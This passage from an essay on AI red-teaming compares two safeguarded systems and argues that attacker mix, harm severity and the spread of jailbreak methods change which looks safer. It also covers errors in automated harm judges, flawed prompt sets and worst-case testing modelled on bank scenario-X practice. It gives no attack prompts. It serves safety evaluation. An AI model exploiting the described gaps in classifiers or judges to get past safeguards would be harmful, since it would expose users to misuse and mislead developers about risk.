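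The ranking can also change without any difference in harm. If an expert sells a working method, and a tenth of the low-effort users obtain it and succeed as often as the expert does, A's overall rate rises to 5.60% and B's only to 4.71%. B has the lower rate once about 7% of low-effort users have the method.

The red team's four measurements stayed the same throughout, while the mix of attackers, the harm they do and how far their methods spread changed. A red team can't measure any of these three by attacking a model. Account records can help estimate the mix, but they may undercount experts, who may hide better than beginners. If experts really made 10% of attempts rather than 2%, A would let through 4.9% of attacks and B 4.6%, and a developer who trusted the records would have wrongly chosen A.

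The measurements can also mislead. Most red teams use a program to judge whether an answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both give harmful answers in half of all cases, and the program judges 80% of the answers correctly for each. It reports a failure rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it tends to miss harmful answers from the first and to label harmless answers from the second as harmful. Developers should therefore check the program's accuracy separately for each system, including how often it makes each kind of error.

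The requests need checking too. One widely used set of "harmful" prompts included a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one in ten of the prompts in its political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A developer could instead draw requests from banned accounts and weight each type by how often it appears there. This would base the goal distribution on records, though it would also reproduce their gaps.

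### The case for testing against a stronger attacker

Some harms are so severe that developers should test against attackers nobody has observed. In the example, the choice depended on whether an expert does more than 4.9 times the harm. For an attack with a biological weapon, that ratio might be a million or more. System B would then be the better choice even if only one attempt in ten million came from an expert.

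Records can't rule out a share that small. If investigators examine *n* attempts and find no expert, they can be 95% confident only that the true share is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After a million attempts, that limit is three in a million, which is still 30 times the share at which B becomes better. The calculation also assumes that the investigators would recognise every expert.

A second argument is that skill spreads once somebody packages it in a product, as the makers of EncroChat's phones did. A developer that tests only against today's typical user may not learn what a jailbreak can do until someone is selling it. The early "dark AI" products show that sellers often fail, but one good product could be enough to spread the skill.

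Records of how people use models also lag behind improvements in the models, so forum posts from 2025 were a poor guide to how people would use them in 2026. A release may stay in use for a year or more, and an open-weight model stays available indefinitely, so a developer has to consider who will use it later. With an agent that does most of the expert's work, a low-effort user could become the kind of attacker the test left out.

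A new AI ability has no record of misuse before its release. Bank testers face the same problem with new attack methods, and the ECB allows intelligence providers to invent scenarios using techniques that they expect but nobody has yet seen.

However, testing against the strongest imaginable attacker has drawbacks. There is no limit to how strong that attacker could be, so a red team can always justify another month of work. Strict safeguards may also obstruct honest users, as an early version of Anthropic's classifiers would have done. A developer that chooses system B to stop experts lets four times as many low-effort attacks succeed. If those attacks are frauds, thousands of people may lose money because the developer was guarding against an expert attack that may never happen.

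The best reply to the worst-case argument is that a programme can run both kinds of test and report them separately. The EU's rules for banks already combine the two. Each test includes at least three scenarios, and at most one may depart from the intelligence and use a forward-looking, possibly fictional threat. TIBER-EU calls this one "scenario-X". Sinha and colleagues also accept speculative threat models, provided the red team makes them realistic and follows them accurately.

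With separate reporting, the developer publishes both the 1.78% expected for system A from the recorded mix of attackers and the 40% for experts, and says where each figure came from. A single average would hide the experts' higher figure, and publishing only the 40% would make it look like a forecast of everyday misuse. ATLAS's three labels could show which tested methods criminals have used and which only researchers have used.

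When the two figures point to different systems, a developer choosing which to release still has to judge how much worse the rare attack would be, and someone has to take responsibility for that judgement. The banks' limit of one speculative scenario also doesn't suit every risk. Fraud leaves many records and each success does limited harm, so most tests for it can follow what fraudsters do. Biological weapons offer very few cases to copy and a single success could kill many people, so a developer has good reason to focus most of its effort on attackers it has never seen.
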